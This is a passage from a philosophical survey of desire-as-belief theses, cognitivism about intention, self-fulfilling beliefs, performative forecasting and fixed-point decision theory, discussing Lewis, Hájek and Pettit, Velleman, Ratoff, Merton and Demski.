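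A weaker thesis, on which desire only roughly matches belief, doesn't avoid the problem, because Hájek and Pettit note that the gap between the two can be very large. If both probabilities start at 1% instead of 1/2, the same remark raises the professor's credence that hiring Meane would be good to about 50%, while the value of hiring him stays at 1%.

Russell and Hawthorne (2016), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, work out what someone would have to believe to satisfy the thesis permanently. She would already have to be certain of what the cynic said about Meane, and of similar claims about other things. If she thinks something might happen and might be good, she would have to be certain that it will happen if it isn't good. They call this the Pessimistic Conclusion.

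### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit question the proof's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the cynic's remark. On the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls an outcome good is reporting that she approves of it. The meaning of "good" then depends on the speaker's state of mind, which changes as she learns. After the remark, "hiring Meane is good" might express a new proposition to which she assigns credence 1/2, and the equation would still hold.

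Lewis had considered this reply and found it "too easy", since almost any number will match the professor's credence in some proposition. Hájek and Pettit answer that being easy doesn't make the reply wrong. They also describe theories on which the meaning changes for a good reason. For example, some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results by the agent's own estimate. On this view, the right drug for a doctor to prescribe depends on what she knows about the patient, so a new test result can change what "right" refers to.

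The subjectivist version has trouble with disagreement. If two professors disagree about whether the appointment is good, each is reporting her own attitude and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds work alike, so they take a difference in approval as a sign of a mistake. That may explain why the professors keep arguing. But subjectivism is still a poor way to turn beliefs into desires, because the belief that one approves of something is true only if one already approves of it.

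Russell and Hawthorne raise another difficulty, which is that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. Suppose a man is looking at a painting that is worth 15 to him if it is a Rembrandt and 5 if it is a forgery. He would know if it were genuine, but it is a forgery and he can't tell. He thinks the odds are even, so he values it at 10. If he now learns that he values it at 10, he can work out that it is a forgery, since he would have valued a real Rembrandt at 15. His correct belief about how much he valued the painting therefore lowers its value to him to 5.

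### Keeping facts and values apart

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what an agent can learn. They split each possible world into a factual part, such as who gets the job, and an evaluative part, which determines what is good. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Learning a pure fact therefore never changes a credence about pure values, so the independence that Lewis's proof requires is never lost. The cynic's remark doesn't count as a pure fact, because it connects who was hired with whether hiring them was good.

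The construction shows that the thesis is consistent in some nontrivial cases, which Lewis had denied. But the restriction is severe, because if "hiring Meane is good" is a pure value claim, the news that he bullies his students can't make the professor less confident of it. Bradley and List prefer a version in which the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. The news about bullying would then make some of these descriptions more probable, and the professor would want to hire Meane less. However, the strength of her desire to hire him would be an average over many descriptions, and would no longer have to equal her credence that hiring him was good.

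Even in this version, moral advice can't count as evidence about what matters. If a wise friend says that loyalty matters more than brilliance, it is a plain fact that the friend said so, and most people would take that fact as some evidence that loyalty does matter more.

Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated in an agent's mind. In that case they would give up Invariance, because the professor's evaluation of A may well change if learning A gives her evidence about whether A is good. But Jeffrey's formula already allows for this, since it weights each world by its probability given A and so includes what she would learn from A. If the values of the worlds stay fixed, Invariance follows from the formula, so giving it up requires some other reason.

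### Whether learning A changes its value

Stefánsson (2014) offers such a reason in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. Jeffrey measured value by how welcome a piece of news would be, and gave a tautology a value of zero because it is never news. Once someone is certain of A, A isn't news to them either, so its value should also be zero. Stefánsson and Bradley find the same idea in Plato, whose Socrates held that people desire only what they don't yet have. They add that someone who is nearly sure of surviving the day won't be very excited to learn that she will.

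In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz argues that the dispute is only about where to put the zero on the desirability scale. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely, with values of 1 and −1, and then learns that she is in the worse one. The value of that world is still −1 on the old scale, but it is 0 on a new scale whose zero is set by what she now knows. Schwarz compares choosing between these scales to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and thinks that no serious conclusion should depend on the choice.

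Schwarz seems to be right, but even if he isn't, the new scale doesn't solve the problem with Lewis's equation. On that scale, everything the agent has learned has the same neutral value, so the equation requires her to have the same credence that each of these things is good. A woman who learned that one friend had recovered and another had died would have to be as confident that the death was good as that the recovery was. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this result by letting the content of "good" change as people learn, as Hájek and Pettit do.

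Schwarz's agent has fixed values for complete worlds and learns only which world she is in. People can also come to value things differently. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's framework to agents who refine their values, and proves a theorem about the benefits of doing so. For these agents, a change in the value of A could be more than a change of scale.

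### Goodness in degrees

Lewis's equation has a fault that doesn't depend on his proof. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. A bystander might be 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, and just as sure about Bob. She also thinks saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. The equation gives saving Ann a value of 0.95, so saving both should have a value of about 1.9, but no credence can be higher than 1.

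The equation treats being confident that something is good as if it were the same as thinking it very good. Russell and Hawthorne mention a box that probably contains something barely worth having, such as a pair of socks, but might contain a deadly python. Getting the box is probably good, but a sensible person wouldn't want it.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that people should desire things in proportion to how much good they expect from them:

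V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A).

Broome's formula passes the test that Lewis's equation failed. If goodness has only the degrees 0 and 1, the expected goodness of hiring Meane is 1/2 both before and after the cynic's remark, because the formula averages goodness only over worlds in which Meane has the job. Stefánsson and Bradley show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's definition of value once worlds are grouped by how good they are.

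Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept the formula. If a world's goodness is just how much the agent wants it, a Humean learns nothing new from the formula. If goodness is objective, the formula describes someone who wants the world to be good and has beliefs about how to make it so. Her beliefs give her new desires, as reading a timetable can make someone want to catch a train. A Humean will point out that she already wanted the world to be good, and the formula doesn't show that this desire came from a belief. The formula may also be vulnerable to proofs like Lewis's, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* shows that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

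### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the view that to want something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about (summarised in Gregory 2022). According to a review of the book in *Mind*, the strength of the desire is how weighty the person believes the reason to be. Someone who is certain that he has a slight reason to eat a biscuit will therefore want it only slightly. Because the strength of a desire is not a credence on this view, Lewis's equation doesn't describe the view and his proof doesn't apply to it.

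However, the view has to fit what people want. Gregory considers Sarah, who says that she has good reasons to give to charity but doesn't want to. He suggests she means that she wants not to give, because she also sees reasons against it. On this reading, she has two conflicting desires, each of which is a belief about reasons.

The review describes a harder case, in which a man who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie and feels strongly drawn to drink it. He knows that it is paint, that it would taste awful and that he has no reason to drink it. If he wants to drink it, his desire is not a belief about reasons. Gregory could answer that the man is only thirsty, and that thirst is a bodily feeling. The reviewer doubts this because the paint's appearance is what attracts the man, and compares his state to an illusion that persists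 after one knows it is an illusion. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, also argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. Gregory's view is more convincing for the professor's vote than for the man's craving, which suggests that at most some desires are beliefs.

### Weaker links between value and belief

Russell and Hawthorne prove that principles much weaker than Lewis's equation also lead to trouble. One is that someone who learns that A is better than B should then value A more than B. This principle doesn't set any desire equal to a credence, and it sounds almost undeniable.

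Suppose a woman already knows that she will receive a million dollars (A) and have a pleasant lunch (B). She then learns that A is better than B. The value of A is how good she expects things to be if A is true. Since she already knows that A is true, this is the same as how good she expects things to be overall. The same goes for B, so the two values are equal and the principle fails. For the principle to hold, she would have to believe that she can't get both the money and the lunch if one is better than the other.

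The proof doesn't depend on the details of probability theory. Its only assumptions about learning are that the order in which someone learns two things makes no difference and that learning the same thing twice adds nothing. But it also measures value by what A would add to what the woman knows. She can know that she will get both the money and the lunch and still care more about the money, in the ordinary sense that she would give up the lunch to keep it. The result therefore counts against linking beliefs about value to this measure of desire, but less clearly against linking them to desire in general.

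Russell and Hawthorne describe a way to keep the principle by giving up the assumption about order. On this approach, "A is better than B" is a test of the agent's present state rather than a fact that rules out possibilities. If she already values A more than B, she passes and nothing changes. Otherwise, she has to reject the statement. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds with values of 5, 10 and 15, where A is true only in the middle one and B is true in the other two. A and B both have an average value of 10, so she rejects "A is better than B". If she then learns that the best world is not the actual one, B's average falls to 5 and she accepts the statement.

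This approach is consistent, but it gives Lewis's opponents little of what they wanted. They hoped the professor could come to want Meane hired because she became convinced that it would be good. If accepting that A is better than B requires already valuing A more, the acceptance can't produce the preference.

### One set of preferences, many beliefs and values

Lewis's proof starts from an agent whose credences and values are known. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found that an agent's preferences don't determine those credences and values. Part of what looks like a belief in one description of an agent can appear as a desire in another, even though both descriptions imply the same choices.

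Set the value of a tautology at zero, as Jeffrey did. Then choose a number *c* and give every statement A a new probability and a new value:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + 1)

V′(A) = V(A) / (cV(A) + 1).

The number *c* must be small enough for cV(A) + 1 to be positive for every A, so that no probability is negative. The new probabilities also have to add up correctly. Multiplying out the definition gives

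P′(A) = P(A) + c × P(A)V(A).

If A and B can't both be true, P("A or B") = P(A) + P(B). By Jeffrey's definition, P × V adds up in the same way. P′ therefore does too, and its value for the tautology is 1 × (0 + 1) = 1.

The new values are still averages of the kind Jeffrey defined, because multiplying P′(A) by V′(A) cancels the factor cV(A) + 1 and leaves P(A)V(A) as before. The agent's preference ranking doesn't change either, since V/(cV + 1) increases whenever V does.

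If two equally likely outcomes have values of 1 and −1, and *c* is 0.2, the new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The new values are 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and −1/0.8, or −1.25. The expected value is still zero. In the first description, the agent is neutral about the odds and cares equally about both outcomes, while in the second she is optimistic but minds the bad outcome more than she likes the good one.

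A coin toss illustrates this optimism. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a bet on heads or no bet. With a bet, heads is worth 1 and tails is worth −1. Without one, both are worth 0. In the original description, heads always has a probability of 1/2. In the new one, the probability is still 1/2 without a bet but 0.6 with one, so she thinks the coin favours her when she has money on it. This wishful thinking never shows in her preferences because the changed values exactly offset it.

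Hájek and Pettit admit that if Lewis's equation holds for one description of an agent, it will fail for others that fit her equally well. They compare this to the claim that water freezes at 0 degrees, which is true only on one scale.

### What would separate them again

Abram Demski (2018) interprets the result geometrically in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*. He represents each event as an arrow with two coordinates, its probability and its probability times its value. The event's value is the arrow's slope, and the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes. In the example above, the arrows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) become (0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.5). Their order by slope stays the same, and rotating all the arrows together by a small angle would also preserve it. An agent's preferences determine the order of the arrows but not which direction represents probability.

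On this reading, probability and value are two aspects of one structure, and the division between them is partly conventional. A commenter on Demski's post considers this an advantage over von Neumann and Morgenstern's older theory, in which the probabilities are given. Jeffrey's theory requires only preferences that fit the agent's current beliefs, and people find it much easier to compare events than complete descriptions of the world.

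Although beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, watching how the agent learns can't separate her beliefs from her values if we can observe only her preferences. After she learns B, her preference between two outcomes is the one she already had between each of them combined with B. Both descriptions agree about those combinations, so they also agree about what she will prefer after learning anything.

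Several additions would restore a unique division. If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be, *c* would have to be zero, because a positive *c* would give a bad enough outcome a negative probability, and a negative *c* would do the same to a good enough one. One could also ask the agent whether heads is more likely when she has bet on it. This asks her to compare probabilities rather than state a preference, and the two descriptions predict different answers.

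An observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Anyone who can read the simulated fox's program can see that it stores its predictions separately from its preferences, even if a different combination of the two would produce the same choices. Demski's reading is therefore better supported as an account of what preferences reveal than of what agents are like.

An agent's desires can be evidence about what she will do. A woman who wants to go to Paris is more likely to go, so she would be ignoring good evidence if she left that out of her prediction. This is why a simpler rule, that how much an agent wants something should make no difference to how likely she thinks it is, is wrong about her own actions, though it is sound for coin tosses.

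## Intention as a belief about what one will do

People can predict their own actions from evidence, as an observer would, but they usually know what they are going to do because they have decided to do it. A woman who says "I will go to the shop" may be predicting it because it is Thursday and she goes every Thursday, or she may be announcing a decision. In both cases, her statement is true if she goes. Some philosophers think her state of mind is also of the same kind in both, because intending to go to the shop is, or at least includes, believing that one will go. Philosophers call this view cognitivism about intention.

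### Forecasts and decisions

Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observation. Someone painting a wall yellow can say so without watching her hand, while a passer-by has to look. If she has decided to paint the door next, she doesn't need to study her past behaviour to know that she will.

"I am going to fail this exam" is Anscombe's example of a sentence that can be a forecast or a decision. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler contrast a student who says it because she hasn't studied with one who says it because failing might impress someone she is in love with. If a friend asks why, the first will give evidence that she will fail, while the second will explain what is good about failing. Both might answer that the exam is very hard, but the first would mean that this makes failure likely, whereas the second may be failing a hard exam on purpose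 to prove a point.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, traces the difference between predicting and deciding to two questions. A tennis player, like anyone else, can ask whether she will lose a match, and she answers with evidence. She can also ask whether to lose it, which nobody else can ask for her, and she answers with reasons for losing. She ends up expecting to lose whether she predicts that she will or decides to.

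### From including a belief to being one

Paul Grice (1971) and Gilbert Harman (1976) held that a person who intends to do something also believes she will do it. Harman, and later Kieran Setiya, added that an intention represents itself as the cause of the action. Setiya argued that deciding would otherwise make no sense. A passenger on a non-stop train to Paris may be sure she will arrive, but she can't sensibly decide to arrive, because her decision would make no difference.

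Marušić and Schwenkler go further and identify the intention with the belief. On their view, the belief is an intention because the person holds it on the basis of practical reasoning, which shows her that the action is worth doing. Suppose a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she wants to share a hotel room. Her question is about the future, but he answers it by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding and what the journey costs, rather than how many weddings he has attended. This is easy to explain if his decision to go is the belief that he will go. Planning provides a similar argument. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet friends there, just as she would if she believed that she would be there, whereas she may sensibly arrange nothing if she merely wants to be there.

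They offer this as the best explanation, not as proof. A reasonable alternative is that Daniel decides to go and then infers from his usual reliability that he will. People normally make this inference too quickly to notice it, but they notice when it fails. Someone who has broken ten resolutions to stop smoking may make an eleventh and still not know whether she will keep it. *Why Cognitivism?* examines the arguments from planning and from how people express their intentions, and finds none of them compelling.

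### Velleman's desire for self-knowledge

Even if an intention is a belief, something has to explain how that belief leads to action. David Velleman's explanation is that agents want to understand what they are doing. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines a person walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why and stops to work it out. His *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* states that agents want to know at any given time what they are doing, and that they achieve this mainly by knowing what they are about to do.

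Suppose a woman is wondering whether to go out for butter or have a rest, and she comes to believe that she will go to the shop. If she sat down instead, she would be doing something she hadn't expected and couldn't quite explain to herself, whereas if she sets off, she will know what she is doing. Her desire for self-knowledge therefore adds to her desire for butter, and her belief that she will go helps cause her to go.

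Not every belief that makes itself true is an intention. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the example of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake, but doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore counts an expectation as an intention only if it makes itself true, the person holds it because he wants it to come true, and it represents itself as having both features. The insomniac has no desire to stay awake, so his belief doesn't qualify.

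Velleman's theory thus relies on two desires. The woman wants butter, which leads her to expect to buy some, and she wants to understand herself, which leads her to do what she expects. Her belief works as a target only because of the second desire, just as the detective's forecast could guide a shopper who wanted to follow it. A Humean could accept nearly all of this, but Velleman also makes the more unusual claim that every agent must have the desire for self-understanding. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) argues that reasoning about what to do needs a definite aim. Telling someone only to act rationally is rather like sending him to hunt "the quarry" without saying what animal that is. Velleman thinks that self-understanding is the aim that practical reasoning needs.

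Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, objects that agents would deny having any such aim. If someone asks a man putting butter in his basket whether he is doing it in order to know what he is doing, he will probably say no. Velleman compares the aim to avoiding pain, which guides how people move about without their thinking of it. Langton answers that people readily acknowledge the aim of avoiding pain when someone points it out, but reject the one Velleman attributes to them. If Velleman is right, they are mistaken about their own purposes whenever they intend anything. People are often wrong about their motives, so this doesn't refute him, but it is awkward for a theory in which agents always seek self-knowledge.

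### A licence to believe

Before the woman decides, she may have no good evidence either way. If she has gone to the shop on about half of such afternoons, her record supports neither "I will go" nor "I will stay". But if her belief determines what she does, whichever statement she believes will come true. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that an agent with this freedom can affirm either of two incompatible statements and be right.

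The case for a licence to believe without prior evidence is that the usual rule against it protects people from false beliefs, and here the belief would not be false. Waiting for evidence would also be pointless, because the best evidence that the woman will go is her belief that she will, which she has to form first.

Langton compares such beliefs to faith. She borrows William James's case of a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap and has no evidence that he can make it. Confidence will help him jump well, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and then fall. Langton points out that the climber's faith goes beyond the evidence, that his desire to get across produces it, and that it helps make itself true. On Velleman's theory, an ordinary intention has the same features.

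Holton separates two worries, whether people can form such beliefs and whether they should. He imagines a box containing a card that has whatever colour a person believes it has. It is hard to see how anyone could come to believe that the card is red while knowing that it would be blue if they believed that instead. Even someone who managed it might be wrong to do so, since beliefs should fit the world, and this one would determine the card's colour.

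Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, has a good answer to the second worry. A belief is correct if things are as it represents them, even if the belief made them that way. The first worry is harder to answer, and Antill makes it more precise. Someone who will be right whatever she believes has no reason to believe that the card is red rather than that it isn't. Her belief is sure to be true, but that doesn't help her find out which colour the card is.

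Antill's solution is that the value of an outcome can sometimes justify believing that it will happen. Suppose a teacher's expectations determine how well her pupils do. If good results would improve the pupils' lives, she has an optimistic reason to believe that they will do well, which is a reason that concerns the benefits of the belief's being true. Antill argues that this justifies her belief because she is in a position to decide what will happen. He doesn't think that any belief can be justified by a pragmatic reason, which concerns the benefits of having the belief, such as the popularity that optimism might bring her. The same goes for the woman who believes that she will go to the shop because going would be good. But her belief now depends on what would be good, as a decision does, and a Humean will say that she also needs a desire if she is to go.

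The comparison with the climber is also a little unfair to ordinary intentions. He has no evidence that confidence will get him across, and if the gap is too wide, he will die however confident he is. The woman has walked to the shop hundreds of times, which gives her excellent evidence that she will go if she believes she will. The licence is much easier to defend if it requires evidence of this sort. Otherwise it might extend to the man in one of Langton's examples, who wrongly thinks that belief in God makes itself true.

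### Doubtful plans and unwanted effects

Michael Bratman objects that people can intend to do things that they don't expect to do. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he will probably cycle past it absentmindedly. Alfred Mele gives the example of a basketball player who intends to make a free throw but thinks he may well miss.

Marušić and Schwenkler reply that in these cases the intention is as limited as the belief. If Petra is worried about an airline strike, she intends and believes only that she will fly to Paris if there is no strike. Annie, who thinks she may stay at home watching Netflix instead of going to a party, has a weak intention to go and an equally weak belief that she will.

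This works well for the strike but less well for the basketball player. Marušić and Schwenkler say that he intends to make the shot on condition that he doesn't shoot it wrongly. But a player who had taken a bribe to miss could also believe that the ball will go in unless he shoots it wrongly. Since the two beliefs have the same content, only the reasoning behind them can distinguish the players.

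Bratman's other objection concerns side effects. Petra believes that her flight will contribute to global warming, but she doesn't intend to contribute to it. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that she expects to fly because she thinks the trip is worthwhile, and expects to pollute because she has evidence that aircraft do. But a sensible person considers the pollution when deciding whether to fly, so both beliefs seem to come from the same reasoning. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that practical reasoning links means to ends. Buying a ticket is a means of getting to Paris, while polluting isn't a means to any of Petra's ends. The distinction is sound, but it depends on Petra having ends. If having an end means wanting something, her belief that she will fly is an intention only because it is connected to a desire.

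### Radical cognitivism

In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) tries to do without separate desires and a separate kind of practical reasoning. On his view, deciding what to do is predicting what one will do, based on evidence alone. He notes that predictive processing, taken at face value, seems to imply the same thing.

Suppose a man has learned from experience that he pursues his own welfare for its own sake. At midday he predicts that he will eat a burrito. He treats the meal as if he had already observed it and infers its most likely causes, which are walking to the food truck, buying a burrito and biting into it. He also unconsciously infers how his muscles are about to contract, and this prediction makes them contract.

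Ratoff has to distinguish intending something from merely foreseeing it. A guest at a party who decides to tell a risqué joke may expect it to offend his prudish host, but he intends only to tell the joke. It isn't enough to say that an intention represents itself as the cause of what it predicts. Bratman describes a pessimistic actor who believes that this very belief will make him stumble over his lines, though he doesn't intend to stumble. Velleman can say that the actor has no desire to stumble, but Ratoff can't appeal to a separate desire.

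He therefore adds to the content of the belief. On his account, to intend to tell the joke is to believe that one will tell it intentionally because this very belief puts one under rational pressure to do so. If the guest believes that he will tell the joke, and that he will tell it only if he starts planning now, he must start planning or give up one of these beliefs. The actor's belief that he will stumble and the guest's belief that he will offend his host are not intentions, because neither outcome requires planning.

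This handles the joke and the actor, but the account of choosing means is less convincing. The most likely cause of a success need not be the best way to achieve it. If the man got his butter, he probably bought it at the badly stocked corner shop, but only because he usually goes there. Ratoff could answer that people also have evidence that they tend to choose effective means. But a Humean can explain that tendency by saying that they want the result, while Ratoff can only cite more evidence about what they usually do.

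Ratoff's treatment of prophecy has a similar weakness. Suppose a reliable seer tells a man that he will murder his father because he is about to believe her, and the belief will press him into planning the murder. If he believes her, his belief has exactly the content of an intention, but he seems only to have foreseen the murder. Ratoff replies that the man can't rationally believe the prophecy, because his whole life is evidence that he wouldn't kill his father for its own sake, and he hasn't inferred that he will do so as a means to something else.

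That reply works because the crime is so out of character. Suppose the seer instead predicts that he will spend the evening cheering up a lonely neighbour, purely for her sake, as he has often done. He has good reason to believe this, and by Ratoff's definitions, if he believes it, he already intends to do it. Yet he may not have considered whether to go, and he may have been hoping for a quiet night.

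Desire is the least developed part of the theory. Ratoff says that desires are beliefs too, but he argues mainly about intentions and the choice of means, and he leaves weakness of will to another paper. If a man predicts that he will look after himself because he always has, the prediction might explain why he continues, but not why he started. Evidence that other people look after themselves doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to explain why they started.

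### Predicting one's own failure

*Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White, 2020) describes a man who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only making a prediction. White sees a kind of bad faith in this, because the man is speculating about his own conduct when he ought to be deciding. Radical cognitivists can't easily make that criticism, because they think deciding is a way of working out from the evidence what one will do.

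Predictions of this kind can still be useful. Professor Procrastinate, a character whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous, receives an invitation to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he is able to do so, but he knows that if he accepts he will never write it. The question is whether he should decline.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people can't use predictions about the choice they are making. If a woman lying in bed judges that she will probably stay there, that is no reason to stay or to get up, and if she got up because of it, the prediction would no longer hold. White accepts this argument but points out that it doesn't cover a case like Procrastinate's, where the decision is about today's invitation and the prediction is about later weeks.

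Marušić has argued separately that predicting one's own free choices is evasive, because it treats something up to the agent as if it were not. White replies with the case of a daughter who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day but usually ends up saying something cruel. The daughter can accept responsibility for whatever she says and still recognise that no resolution she makes now will settle what she will say. White thinks the daughter should arguably send an email instead.

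One could defend the email by expected value. If a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20, and cruelty is as likely as kindness, the call has an expected value of −5. White thinks this method would justify too much. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. Expected value favors telling it now, since a betrayal with some benefit is better than one with none. White's rule is that a predicted failure to do the best thing can justify the second-best only for reasons that don't count against the best. Sparing a mother's feelings is also a reason for a kind call, so it can justify the email. Popularity can't justify telling the secret, because it is a reason against keeping it, and Pierre's duty to his friend had already outweighed that reason.

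Hieronymi compares Procrastinate with people who predict that they will do what they think they should. In one example, a man's best friend is certain that he will decide to adopt a child. He trusts her judgement and becomes certain too, but he hasn't decided, because he doesn't yet see the reasons as she says he will. Despite his certainty, he still has a decision to make, because the adoption depends on his decision. By contrast, if he has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever he does, the outcome is uncertain but he has nothing to decide. Hieronymi concludes that Procrastinate's trouble is that he predicts behaviour he thinks is wrong, not that he predicts his own behaviour. She thinks he should decline the invitation.

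In another of Hieronymi's cases, a woman pays neuroscientists to ensure that she will decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, shortly before then, she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she changes her mind and goes. Hieronymi thinks this is possible, but it is a problem for cognitivism. If deciding to stay in were simply believing that she would stay in, the woman would hold contradictory beliefs, and she doesn't seem confused about what will happen. A cognitivist could say that she intends to stay only if the scientists don't intervene, but since she is sure that they will, that would hardly be a decision to stay.

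## Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Beliefs about things other than one's own actions can also make themselves true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings. The bank can't repay everyone at once, so within two days it is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

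A belief can bring about an outcome that nobody who holds it wants. The depositors' belief that the bank would fail led to its failure, as a goal might have, but none of them had that goal. Each wanted to keep his savings, and the belief gave him a reason to withdraw them.

People who hold a self-fulfilling belief will usually see it confirmed. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, explains why this confirmation can be worthless. Suppose an economist uses a bad theory to predict that a bank will collapse, publishes the prediction and so causes the collapse. The announcement would have caused the collapse whether the theory was true or false, so the collapse is no evidence for the theory.

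In a milder case, three people each toss a coin to decide whether to vote for X or Y. An analyst suspects that the first will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X is three times as likely to win when her suspicion is true as when it is false (3/4 against 1/4). If she announces her prediction and persuades the second voter to back X, a win is only twice as likely (1 against 1/2), so it is weaker evidence for her suspicion.

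### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) discusses an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant something else, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. A forecaster whose audience reacts like this might seem bound to be wrong.

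Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls that year. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) explains the reasoning. Let P be the published forecast of a price, and let R(P) be the price after people react to the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. A fixed point is a forecast or credence that remains correct after the world has reacted to it.

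Suppose an economist publishes a forecast of P dollars a tonne for wheat, where P is between 0 and 300, and wheat then sells for 300 − P/2 dollars. A forecast of 260 leads farmers to plant a lot, and the price falls to 170, while a forecast of 100 leads them to plant little, and the price rises to 250. But a forecast of 200 leads to a price of 200. The economist can therefore publish an accurate forecast if he takes the farmers' reaction into account.

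A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting price up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. If prices must stay between 0 and 300, the curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the price can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the price can't be above 300. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

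If the reaction does jump, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2. Infections are certain to be few with distancing and many without it. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. The forecaster can instead make a conditional forecast, "many infections without distancing, few with it", which is correct whatever the government does.

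The theorem also doesn't show how to find a correct forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe him. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data. Harel concludes that prediction is sometimes impossible.

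A forecaster may have the opposite problem of too many correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. Evidence about the bank and its customers can establish this, but it can't favour one of the three, since each will be true if the newspaper publishes it. The newspaper has to choose on some other basis, and an obvious one is which outcome would be best.

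### Picking the best fixed point

Abram Demski builds a decision theory on this idea in *FixDT* (2023), an online essay that gives Scott Garrabrant the most credit for it. The name stands for fixed-point decision theory. Most decision theories take an agent's credences as given and ask what it should do. FixDT starts a step earlier, with a map *b* from credences to credences. For every credence *p* that the agent might hold, *b*(*p*) is the credence that would be accurate if it held *p*. (In general, *p* is a whole probability distribution, but a single event is enough to show how the theory works.)

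The agent then follows two rules. The first is that it may hold only a fixed point of its map:

b(p) = p.

Second, if there are several fixed points, the agent must hold the one with the highest expected utility, calculated with *p*'s own credences. A newspaper that followed FixDT and disliked bank runs would publish 10%.

Demski calls the map a "belief", although it is more like a theory about the effects of believing things. Ordinary beliefs are a special case. If an agent thinks that tomorrow's chance of rain is 30% whatever it believes, its map sends every credence to 30%. That is the only fixed point, so wishing for sunshine doesn't change the agent's credence. Under FixDT, an agent's desires can therefore influence its credences only where the evidence leaves more than one accurate credence. In this respect, FixDT formally resembles the philosophers' licence to believe without prior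 evidence.

Demski requires the map to be continuous so that it always has at least one fixed point. Otherwise an agent could have no stable credence in a statement such as "my credence in this statement is below 1/2", which is true if the agent doubts it and false if the agent doesn't. He defends the requirement by saying the map represents the agent's limited knowledge of itself, so it may replace a sudden jump with a steep slope.

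It is hard for an agent to hold an inaccurate credence for its good effects if it knows what those effects are, because it then already has another credence, the one that the map gives as accurate. Suppose a patient would recover faster if she were certain of recovery, but she knows that certainty would give her only a 90% chance. She then expects to recover with probability 90%, so she can hardly be certain at the same time.

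### How credences can replace actions

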